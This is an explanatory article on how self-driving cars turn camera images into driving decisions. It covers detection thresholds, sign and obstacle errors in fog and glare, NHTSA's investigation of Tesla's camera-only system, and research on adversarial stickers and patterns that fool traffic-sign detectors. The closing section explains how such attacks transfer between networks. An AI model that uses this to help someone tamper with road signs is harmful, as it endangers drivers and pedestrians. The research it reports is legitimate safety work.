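# Vision-based decisions in self-driving cars: how sign, signal and obstacle errors lead to unsafe driving, and how the risk is measured

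## How does a car turn camera images into a driving decision?

In an automated car, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The software works from a description of the road ahead that covers lanes, other road users, signs and the state of the traffic lights. Cameras supply much of this description, including nearly all the information about the wording of signs and the colour of lights, because road authorities design these for human eyes.

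Mistakes in the description can cause unsafe driving. A car may run a stop sign because its software didn't detect the sign, or brake hard on an open road for a sign that doesn't exist. It may also describe a junction correctly and still pull out at the wrong moment. A bystander may not be able to tell whether the car described the scene wrongly or made a bad decision, but engineers fix these errors in different parts of the system.

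The classical self-driving system is a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its stages: sensors collect data, localization estimates the car's position, perception detects and classifies what is around the car, prediction forecasts how other road users will move, planning chooses a path and speed, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

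### From camera frame to brakes

A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stop sign 60 metres away. Its forward camera produces a frame, which is a grid of coloured pixels. A neural network, the detector, searches the frame for the kinds of object it has learned from labelled examples. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) divides current detectors into one-stage networks such as YOLO, known for speed, and two-stage networks such as Faster R-CNN, known for accuracy. A one-stage network finds and classifies objects in a single pass, while a two-stage network proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. Both kinds give each detected object a class ("stop sign"), a box (the rectangle of pixels around it) and a confidence (a score between 0 and 1). The confidence is not a measured probability, so more or fewer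 than nine in ten of the boxes that score 0.9 may be right.

Detections flicker from frame to frame, so the next stage, tracking, links them over time. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how an open-source driving system does this for vehicles and pedestrians. The tracker predicts where each known object should be, matches new detections to those predictions, updates the matched tracks, drops stale tracks and starts new ones. It publishes the result ten times a second and keeps a track when one detector briefly loses the object. Sign recognition needs similar tracking, and many production systems also remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, a design called spatial memorization.

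The software also has to work out where the sign is. A single camera image records directions, not distances, so the software has to infer distance, for example from the sign's apparent size. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide covers 1,200 × 0.75 / 60 = 15 pixels at 60 metres and 60 pixels at 15 metres. An error of one pixel in the width of the box therefore shifts the distance estimate by about 4 metres at 60 metres, but by only a quarter of a metre at 15 metres. The software must also determine which road the sign applies to, because at an angled junction a stop sign for the side street may be in plain view of the main road.

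A detailed map can do much of this work. Autoware's *Stop line* guide describes a map format in which a stop sign is an entry that links a lane to a line across the road. The planning module for stop lines uses only these entries, so the camera does not need to find the sign. This removes one source of missed detections (real signs or objects that perception does not report), but the car then depends on the map matching the street. A map can give only the position of a traffic light, because its signal changes. Autoware projects each mapped light on the route into the camera image, searches that region for the exact light, and classifies its colour and arrows. It also uses laser measurements to mark lights hidden from the camera.

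The planner now has a stop line and a distance, and the next step can be simple. Autoware's *Stop Line* module, for example, inserts a stop point in the path, allowing for the car's length and a margin, and sets the planned speed beyond that point to zero. The control layer turns the planned speeds into braking. Once the car has stood still for a set time, the module lifts the restriction. This rule does not check for cross traffic; judging whether there is room to go is a separate task.

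The car must do all this in time to brake. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s², the stopping distance v²/2a is about 32 metres. A car 60 metres from the sign can therefore travel another 28 metres, which takes roughly two seconds, before it must brake harder than 3 m/s². At ten updates a second, the software has about twenty chances to detect the sign in time.

### Thresholds, precision and recall

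Whether twenty chances are enough depends partly on the detector's confidence threshold. A detector produces many candidate boxes, most with low confidence, and the software discards those that score below a threshold chosen by engineers. A high threshold causes more missed detections, while a low one lets through more false detections, meaning objects or signs that perception reports although they are not there. In Autoware, the camera-only detector BEVDet keeps every object that scores at least 0.2, while the standard laser-based detector uses 0.35. The designers had planned a high threshold for camera-only detection to limit false detections, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

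The trade-off is between precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the object's true outline by some minimum, often half of the total area the two cover.

Suppose a set of test images contains five stop signs, and the detector outputs six boxes. Their confidence scores are 0.95 (right), 0.90 (right), 0.70 (wrong, a round red advertisement), 0.60 (right), 0.40 (wrong) and 0.30 (right). The detector misses the fifth sign.

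| Threshold | Boxes kept | Right | False detections | Missed signs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% |

Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. Going down the list from the highest confidence, one records the precision at each real sign, adds these values and divides by the total number of real signs: (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/6 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean over all classes. If the same detector scores 0.80 on speed-limit signs and 0.62 on traffic lights, its mAP across the three classes is 0.70. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve and in the overlap they require, so their mAP figures are not directly comparable.

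A per-frame recall score does not give the chance that a car will run the sign. If recall were 60% per frame and errors were independent, the chance of missing the sign in ten consecutive frames would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. But errors on the road are seldom independent. For example, a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually still hides it in the next.

### Modules, end-to-end models and models that use language

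The modular chain lets engineers trace failures. When a car runs a stop sign, they can check the logs to see whether the detector reported the sign, the tracker kept it and the planner inserted a stop point. But errors in perception pass to later stages, which can amplify them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this weakness central to their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that nobody can write rules for every rare situation on the road.

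An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a neural network that turns sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration, with no hand-written steps in between. Developers train the whole network jointly, using errors in the final path to adjust even the layers that process raw pixels. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, the industry's turning point because it replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. They describe training in two steps. The model first learns to copy recorded human driving, which is called imitation learning. It then trains on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, through reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins and correct yielding.

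An end-to-end model learns to stop at stop signs from examples of drivers who stopped, rather than from a rule written by a programmer, and this imitation tends to carry over the drivers' biases as well. Its faults are also harder to trace than those of a modular system. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that it is often difficult to identify the source of an error or justify a decision. The boundary between the two designs is not absolute, though. UniAD, a research model in the survey by Hu and colleagues, trains perception and planning together but keeps them as recognisable parts, so engineers can still inspect the intermediate results.

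Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are end-to-end models built on a network that handles images and text. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of images from perhaps six to eight cameras, the car's own speed and steering, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and sometimes laser data. F is the vision-language network, and H, the action head, is a smaller component that converts the network's internal result into an action a. The action may be a series of points for the car to drive through, a set of steering, throttle and brake values, or a command in words. Large networks are slow for a task with deadlines of a second or two, so in some designs the language model reasons about the scene at its own speed while a fast conventional planner produces the path.

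Supporters of VLAs argue that language restores some of the transparency lost in end-to-end driving. According to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), models that go straight from vision to action offer no principled way to inspect their reasoning or steer them with explicit commands. A VLA may output reasons before it acts, but these help an investigator only if they actually determined the action, which the architecture does not guarantee. Fortune (2025) also reported practical drawbacks to using EMMA, a model of this family from the robotaxi company Waymo, as a standalone driver: it was expensive to run, could process only a few image frames and used neither laser nor radar data.

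Mixed designs are also appearing. Autoware's *Architecture design* for version 2.0 puts AI planning next to the older rule-based modules. Several generators are meant to propose paths, and a selector is meant to check them and pick one, but the selector does not yet run in the 2.0.0 release.

Testing has to suit the system's design. Open-loop testing compares a model's output with recorded driving, so a mistake in one frame has no effect on the next. Closed-loop testing lets the output control the car, usually in simulation, so a late brake or a drifting path changes what the cameras record afterwards, and errors can build up.

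### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar, radar and maps

Carmakers also disagree about which sensors the software should use. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and radar, which measures distance and speed by radio waves. The sixth-generation system announced by Waymo (2024) has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres around the car. According to Waymo (2026), the system uses cameras to identify the colours of lights and read road signs, lidar, which works in the dark, to add accurate distances to what the cameras record, and radar to track the distance, speed and size of objects in rain or snow. Automotive Dive reports that Waymo's cars also determine their exact position by matching live sensor data with detailed custom maps.

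The extra sensors help far more with obstacles than with signals. A lidar can detect a stopped lorry that a camera misses in glare, but it cannot distinguish a red light from a green one. Even a car with 23 of these sensors depends on its cameras for the colour of a light, unless the light broadcasts its state by radio.

The main argument for using cameras alone is cost. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that a Waymo vehicle's hardware costs roughly ten times as much as a comparable Tesla's. They also interpret the first months of Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, which began in June 2025, as evidence that cameras alone can perform robustly within a defined area. However, the pilot used a small fleet with a safety employee in the passenger seat, so it provides little evidence about rare events.

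### Who is responsible for catching the error

The consequences of a missed stop sign depend partly on whether a human is supposed to be watching. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard six levels of automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed together, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in limited conditions, but a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver as long as it stays within the conditions its makers intended.

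The levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, not how well the system drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can carry out most or all of an urban trip, but the driver is still responsible at every junction. Some people in the industry call such products "L2++", a label SAE does not use. Driver supervision is a weak safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* concludes from the agency's crash investigations that Level 2 systems have considerable limitations in detecting hazards and that drivers can disengage from the task for long periods. Level 4 cars carry passengers without relying on a driver to supervise. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix among the US cities with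 such services, and finds no Level 5 car in use anywhere.

A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that draft United Nations rules would require a manufacturer to describe the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic that the system can handle. The ODD helps investigators explain a crash, because a car that misses a stop sign in fog may have been operating outside its ODD, whereas the same miss on a clear day in a mapped district is a failure of the driving system itself.

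### What sign recognition does in production cars

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) finds signs in camera images and identifies what they require. It reached production in 2008, long before robotaxis, on the Opel and Vauxhall Insignia. Early systems read little more than round European speed-limit signs. By 2023 TSR was common, and Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of it at no fewer than 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

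In many cars, TSR only displays the current speed limit on the dashboard. In others, it supports intelligent speed assistance, which warns a driver who exceeds the limit and in some designs also limits acceleration. Systems that only inform or warn fall outside SAE's levels, and a sign they misread poses little danger as long as the driver is paying attention to the road.

Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a section of its owner's manual, describes a beta feature that slows the car for every traffic light it detects, including green ones, and for stop signs and some road markings. It relies mainly on the forward cameras, supplemented by map data. The touchscreen shows a red line where the car will stop, and the driver presses the accelerator to continue. At a stop sign, pressing it has no effect until the car has stopped. The manual warns that false detections can slow the car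 unnecessarily and that the feature may fail in conditions such as heavy rain, direct sunlight, sharp curves or a large vehicle close ahead. When no red line appears, the car does not slow for the junction, and the driver is responsible for stopping.

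## Why do cars misread signs and signals or miss obstacles?

A car can misread a sign that nobody has tampered with. Rain, low sun, a parked van and weathering all leave the detector with less information about the sign. Even with a perfect image, the car can make errors because a sign may look like a different one, apply only at certain hours or apply to another lane.

### What the camera fails to record

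Distance is the most ordinary cause. In the earlier example, where the lens has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a speed-limit sign 0.6 metres wide covers 12 pixels at 60 metres, with three or four for the width of each digit. A traffic-light lamp 0.3 metres wide covers six. A detector may find a round sign at that range well before the image is detailed enough to tell a 3 from an 8. A longer lens puts more pixels on each object but narrows the view, so many cars have both a narrow and a wide forward camera.

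Buses, branches and parked vans hide signs at the kerb, often until the car is a few metres away. Tracking and spatial memorization do not help here because they only retain signs the car has already detected.

As signs age, red paint fades towards pink, dirt lowers the contrast of the lettering, and the reflective film that returns headlight beams to the driver wears out. An old sign may therefore look fine by day but almost black at night. Traffic lights can be so bright against a dark sky that the camera's pixels reach their maximum value in all three colours, which makes the centre of a red light look white.

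Glare causes errors through the same limit. When the sun is behind a sign, the camera has to shorten its exposure to avoid a white frame, which makes the shaded face of the sign look almost black. Light scattered inside the lens or by a dirty windscreen also washes out the rest of the image. A short exposure can also record a lit LED signal as dark, because many of these signals pulse a hundred or more times a second, too fast for people to notice, and the exposure can fall between two pulses.

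### Similar signs, conditional signs and other lanes' signals

Sign designers reuse shapes so that drivers recognise a warning or a speed limit at a glance. The specific meaning then depends on a small part of the sign. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) reports that, in experiments, networks such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, frequently mistook a "Speed Limit 20" sign for "Speed Limit 70" and a "School Crossing" sign for "Cycles Crossing".

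A car can also read a sign correctly but apply it wrongly. Many European lorries carry a sticker on the back showing their own maximum speed, which looks like a speed-limit sign but doesn't apply to the drivers behind. Other limits apply only in rain, to heavy vehicles or during school hours. The condition is usually on a smaller plate under the sign, in lettering that covers even fewer pixels than the number above it. The software must then check the condition against the clock, the weather or a flashing beacon.

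A petition to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), alleges that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis drive too fast in school zones while the lower limit is in force (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). NHTSA opened a file on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition. The file lists four reports and no crashes, and three of the reports are social media posts supplied by the petitioner. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed a sign or misjudged whether the lower limit was in force, or their planner may have chosen the wrong speed.

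The hardest part of reading traffic lights may be finding the right one. A junction can have one signal for the left-turn lane and another three metres to the side for traffic going straight on. For a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the two signals are 1,200 × 3 / 60 = 60 pixels apart in the image at a distance of 60 metres. A system that uses a map to predict where each light should appear depends on its estimate of the car's heading. An error of three degrees shifts every prediction by about 63 pixels, enough for the turn signal to appear at the position predicted for the other one. Where junctions are close together, a green light at the second may also be visible above a red light at the first. A car that passes a red light may therefore have classified every lamp correctly but followed the wrong one. This possibility matters for NHTSA's separate inquiry, under *Information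 Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), into how Tesla's system responds to signals and signs.

### Why some confusions cost more than others

An accuracy score weights all errors equally, even though some are more dangerous than others. A car that mistakes a 20 limit for a 70 may accelerate past a school, whereas one that mistakes a school crossing for a cycle crossing still has a reason to slow down. Gao and colleagues account for this difference with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing and ranking the ways a system can fail. They score each confusion as R = P × S, where P is its probability and S is its severity. They leave out the method's usual third factor, the chance of catching the fault before it does harm, because sign recognition runs in real time.

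Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier reads a 20 as a 70 once in 1,000 signs, with a severity of 10, and confuses the two crossing signs five times in 1,000, with a severity of 1. The risk is 0.001 × 10 = 0.010 for the speed-limit error and 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 for the crossing error. Removing the crossing errors would therefore raise accuracy five times as much as removing the speed-limit errors, but would reduce the risk only half as much.

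The severities are judgements that depend on what the car does with the result. If the car sets its own speed, reading a 20 sign as a 70 is dangerous. Reading a 70 sign as a 20 can also cause harm, because a car that brakes to 20 on a fast road may be hit from behind.

### What the older sign datasets proved

Judged by accuracy alone, researchers seemed to have solved sign recognition long ago. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), from 2011, contains more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes. The winning entry in its competition classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for human volunteers. The result showed that a neural network could learn to distinguish dozens of sign types, despite blur and uneven light, at least as well as people could from the same pictures.

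But the task was much narrower than driving. Every image in GTSRB is a close crop around one sign, so the network never had to find a sign in a street scene or recognize that there was none. The test images also came from the same country and collection effort as the training images. The score doesn't measure how far away the sign was when the network first classified it correctly, which is what matters for braking.

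In more recent work using GTSRB and one other dataset, Gao and colleagues found that single networks lose much of their performance when someone adds small computed changes to the images, too faint for people to see. Such changes are a deliberate attack and do not occur by chance, but the failures show that the classifiers rely on different features than people do. For natural conditions, a more useful test moves a camera towards a sign and records when detection succeeds.

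### A stop sign in simulated fog, rain and glare

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to simulate a car driving at 30 mph (48 km/h) along a straight road towards a stop sign. They ran the camera images through five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. For each distance, they calculated the mean of the five confidence scores for "stop sign", counting any score under 0.20 as zero, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the detectors disagreed.

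The test has a simple pass mark: the mean must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance, and must stay there. The stopping distance in metres is

sd = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. With a reaction time of about one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car needs 13 metres to react and 12 to brake, and the authors set the limit at 25.55 metres. On wet asphalt with f = 0.25 the total is about 51 metres.

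The first set of experiments covered 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, from a clear view to a fire engine behind the sign that camouflaged it. A second set of 1,056 scenarios extended the weather to the simulator's extremes and added trees, bushes, poles, graffiti and altered signs. In good weather with nothing in the way, the mean passed 0.75 well before the limit, and many other scenarios had equally good results. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun worsened results most. YOLOv8's confidence fell steadily as the fog thickened, whatever the obstruction, and its results varied most in dense fog and darkness.

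The eight simulated runs described in detail were chosen because they went badly, so the table shows how detection fails but not how often.

| Sign | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind an ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Heavy rain at night | About 0 | 12.5 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
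| Partly behind an ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog at night | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind a tree | Extreme rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered colour, contrast and texture | Clear, high sun | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colour, contrast and texture | Sun directly ahead | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered colour, contrast and texture | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The clearest natural example is the run with a parked ambulance on a clear day, where the car became confident of the sign only at 13.5 metres. Braking alone takes 12.4 metres at this speed, which left less than a tenth of a second to react. Bad weather added only a metre or two to the delay, so the parked ambulance caused nearly all of it. In the rainy night run, confidence also fell from 0.68 at 16.55 metres to 0.55 three metres later. A planner that had started braking at the higher score might then have released the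 brakes.

The glare test shows that an altered stop sign scores poorly against a bright sky, but not how an ordinary one would fare in glare. With the sun directly ahead, the mean score was about 0.40 at the stopping distance, rose to 0.82, and fell back to 0.40 at 16.55 metres. The sign in that run had altered colours and texture, and the same kind of altered sign in clear light with a high sun also scored about 0.40 at the stopping distance and 0.42 at 16.55 metres. The alteration could therefore account for most of the failure. The sun was also set ten degrees below the horizon, a position treated as night elsewhere in the paper.

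The team checked its findings with two drives in a real, human-driven car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the mean passed 0.75 at 28 metres, then dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres before recovering. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance. While the mean was near zero, all five detectors missed the sign and the standard deviation was tiny, so a safeguard that relied on disagreement between them would have raised no alarm. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a vote among several classifiers.

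These numbers may not apply directly to cars on sale. The detectors were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, and a carmaker that trains on its own road images should do better. The pass mark is also strict. If four detectors score 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the mean is 0.72 and the run fails. Other choices make the results look better than they should. The rainy runs kept the dry-road limit of 25.55 metres, and the braking distance implies a deceleration of about 7 m/s², more than twice what passengers find comfortable. CARLA's images also have no motion blur, and its weather is simplified. The absolute distances are therefore uncertain, but the runs show something that a dataset of cropped signs cannot, which is that the detectors eventually recognised every one of these signs, but too late.

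### Why cars miss obstacles

Obstacles, unlike stop signs, have no standard shape and no fixed place that a map can record. A detector learns a list of classes from labelled examples, and a mattress, a fallen ladder or a trailer lying on its side may match none of them. The detector may then report nothing, or report a familiar class with a confidence too low to pass the threshold. Even ordinary road users can fail to match any class when they appear in an unusual combination, as a woman pushing a bicycle did before the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

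More data helps with rare objects only up to a point. Vassilev and colleagues regard training on examples of every road condition as the only known remedy, but they call it very hard to complete because images are expensive to collect and label, and roads vary endlessly. Simulated images are cheaper, but training on them can make a detector worse on real ones.

Contrast matters for common objects too. A pale trailer against a bright sky or a dark car on an unlit road leaves only a faint edge in the image, and fog weakens that edge further with distance. Koschmieder's law, a standard approximation, gives an object's contrast with its background at distance d as C₀·e^(−βd), where C₀ is the contrast at close range and β measures how strongly the air scatters light. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 30 metres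 ahead keeps about 41% of its contrast, and one 60 metres ahead keeps about 17%.

Airborne dust scatters light in much the same way, but it often comes in clouds with sharp edges, so the view can go from clear to useless within a second. Glare adds stray light to the image regardless of how far away objects are, and it may blot out one part of the frame while the rest stays sharp. In all these conditions, the detector can report no vehicle ahead, just as it would on an empty road. The software needs another way to determine whether the camera would have shown a vehicle if one had been there.

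Engineers call this check degradation detection. It can be a second network that labels each frame as clear or impaired, and it has a threshold. A low threshold makes the car warn its driver in every patch of evening sun, so drivers learn to ignore the warnings, while a high threshold makes the warning late. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 111 metres to stop. The car covers 28 metres a second at that speed, so the warning has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle ahead.

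### The US investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

The largest official inquiry into camera-based driving centres on degradation detection. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing radar in its cars with a camera-only design called Tesla Vision, and developed a degradation check at the same time. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged was in a fatal crash. The car, a 2021 Model Y, struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the check the next day.

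On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes. By the time the agency closed this stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, again with a late alert or none. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

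The last finding means that two safeguards failed together. The car lost track of the vehicle ahead, so it could not brake for it, and it did not warn the driver in time to take over. The car also had no way to clear the conditions involved. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) sets aside ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with, and concentrates on glare, fog and airborne dust.

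Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its updated check, had the cars carried it, may have affected three of them. By Tesla's analysis, the update would have made no difference in the other six. The trade-press article *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* (CBT News) says the update "may have prevented" the three crashes, which goes further than NHTSA's wording, because an earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to under-reporting, so nine is a minimum. A crash rate can't be calculated from this count without the monthly mileage driven with FSD, which NHTSA was still requesting in July 2026.

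On the day it closed the evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage before either a recall request or a closure. A second document with the same title, which opened the analysis, gives the number of cars as 3,203,754 and adds six recent incidents for study. NHTSA was now concerned about the updated check as well as the original, but did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

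NHTSA's information request followed on 2 July 2026, with 24 numbered demands. Several concern the trade-off between missed and false alarms. NHTSA asks for the counts of correct and incorrect results for two versions of Tesla's check, the thresholds, and details of any changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including their effect on missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A silent yellow message makes false alarms less annoying but real ones easier to overlook.

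The agency also asks Tesla to reconcile its design with its public statements. The company had posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a video in which FSD was said to struggle in fog, rain and direct sunlight. But Tesla's owner's manual lists heavy rain and direct sunlight among the conditions in which its traffic-light feature may fail. A driver who believes the posts has less reason to watch the road in the conditions the agency is investigating.

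Little of Tesla's reply is public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for the whole of one earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer the July 2026 letter. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency granted Tesla's request for six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of the demands, including those about individual crashes and past design changes. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

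Tesla's main public answer to the glare problem is a "direct photon-counting" capability, which it said on an April 2025 earnings call eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The phrase appears to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw readings, which keep some of the range between dark and bright that processing discards. That could well help the network detect a shaded car beside a low sun, but it cannot recover detail from pixels that the sun has driven to their maximum, or restore light that dust scattered before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

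### Would radar have helped?

Critics of Tesla's design see the nine crashes as the predictable result of removing radar. Fog, dust and glare impair all of a car's cameras at once, so extra cameras add little protection. Automotive radar can still detect a vehicle ahead because its waves, about four millimetres long, pass through fog and fine dust with little loss. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* makes this argument, which closely fits the finding that the system lost track of vehicles ahead. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk before the removal that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

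In messages that Electrek published, Musk granted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the system less safe by adding noise. His argument has some merit. Conventional automotive radar separates objects poorly by angle and height, so a metal bridge or sign gantry can resemble a stopped vehicle in the lane. If the software acts on such echoes, the car brakes unnecessarily, but ignoring them loses much of radar's benefit for detecting stationary obstacles. Engineers also need a rule for choosing between radar and camera when they disagree, and a system with a bad rule may perform worse than a camera alone.

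The argument has weakened with time because, as Electrek points out, high-resolution imaging radar is now widely available. Electrek is openly critical on this subject, however, and it goes beyond the evidence about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA. It infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar catches what cameras miss, but the contents are not public. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras in the nine crashes, and has demanded the test records and internal messages behind it.

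Adding sensors does not fully solve the problem either. Vassilev and colleagues note that heavy rain can hamper lidar and that perception remains inconsistent in bad weather even when a system combines several kinds of sensor. The defect NHTSA alleges is that the system fails to recognise impaired vision and warn the driver in time, not that it lacks radar. Tesla could in principle fix this with cameras alone, by adding a check that slows the car or returns control to the driver early, but the system would then be unavailable more often.

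The choice between the two designs depends on measurements that Tesla may have but outsiders lack, including the distance at which its cameras detect a vehicle in fog, smoke and glare, and how the system performed in such conditions before and after Tesla moved away from radar in 2021. NHTSA asks for both in its letter.

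## Can a tampered sign fool a production car?

Someone tampering with a sign can search for the change that most misleads a detector, whereas glare and dust impair a camera by chance. The two main forms of tampering are hiding attacks, which keep a car from detecting a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that is not there. Both have worked on production cars, but published hiding attacks fail far more often on those cars than on the research networks their designers used.

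### Why a printed pattern can mislead a network

A detector is a neural network that turns pixel values into scores. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until pictures of stop signs get a high stop-sign score. An attacker changes the picture instead of the network. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines the result, an adversarial example, as an input x + Δ that the network gets wrong even though the change Δ stays within a small limit.

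Small changes can be enough because a picture has so many pixels. For a slight change, the score g behaves almost like a weighted sum:

g(x + Δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·Δ

The gradient ∇g(x) lists how strongly each pixel value affects the score. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. Suppose changing any one of them by one unit moves the score by 0.001. Random dirt that shifts every value by one unit, some up and some down, typically moves the score by about 0.06, because most of the effects cancel. If an attacker chooses the direction of each shift so that all the effects move the score the same way, it changes by about 3.

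A camera on the road would not register such faint changes, so physical attacks use bolder patterns. These have to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. The attacker rarely has access to the car's network, so they usually have to design the pattern on a different one and hope that both make the same mistake. Yan and Yin call this a transfer attack.

An attack designed against one neural network often fails on others. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an older pattern meant to look like a stop sign to a detector. It succeeded in 98.6% of test images on the network its designers had used, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven others.

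Patterns transfer better when they exploit something many networks share. Ma and colleagues generated attack images that each lacked one feature of a stop sign, then showed them to a detector and to 100 people. When the lettering was missing, people recognised a stop sign in 19% of the images and the detector in 82%. When the octagonal shape was missing, the figures were 35% and 62%. People relied most on the word, while the network relied more on shape and colour. The network can therefore detect a stop sign in a poster that a driver sees as street art. The detector still reported a stop sign in 54% of the images that had none of the tested features, so shape and colour do not fully explain its decisions.

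### The 2017 stickers and the argument over cropping

In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier they had trained misread the sign in the way they intended in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. In one example, it classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

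Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same team's images and videos, and both detected the tampered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

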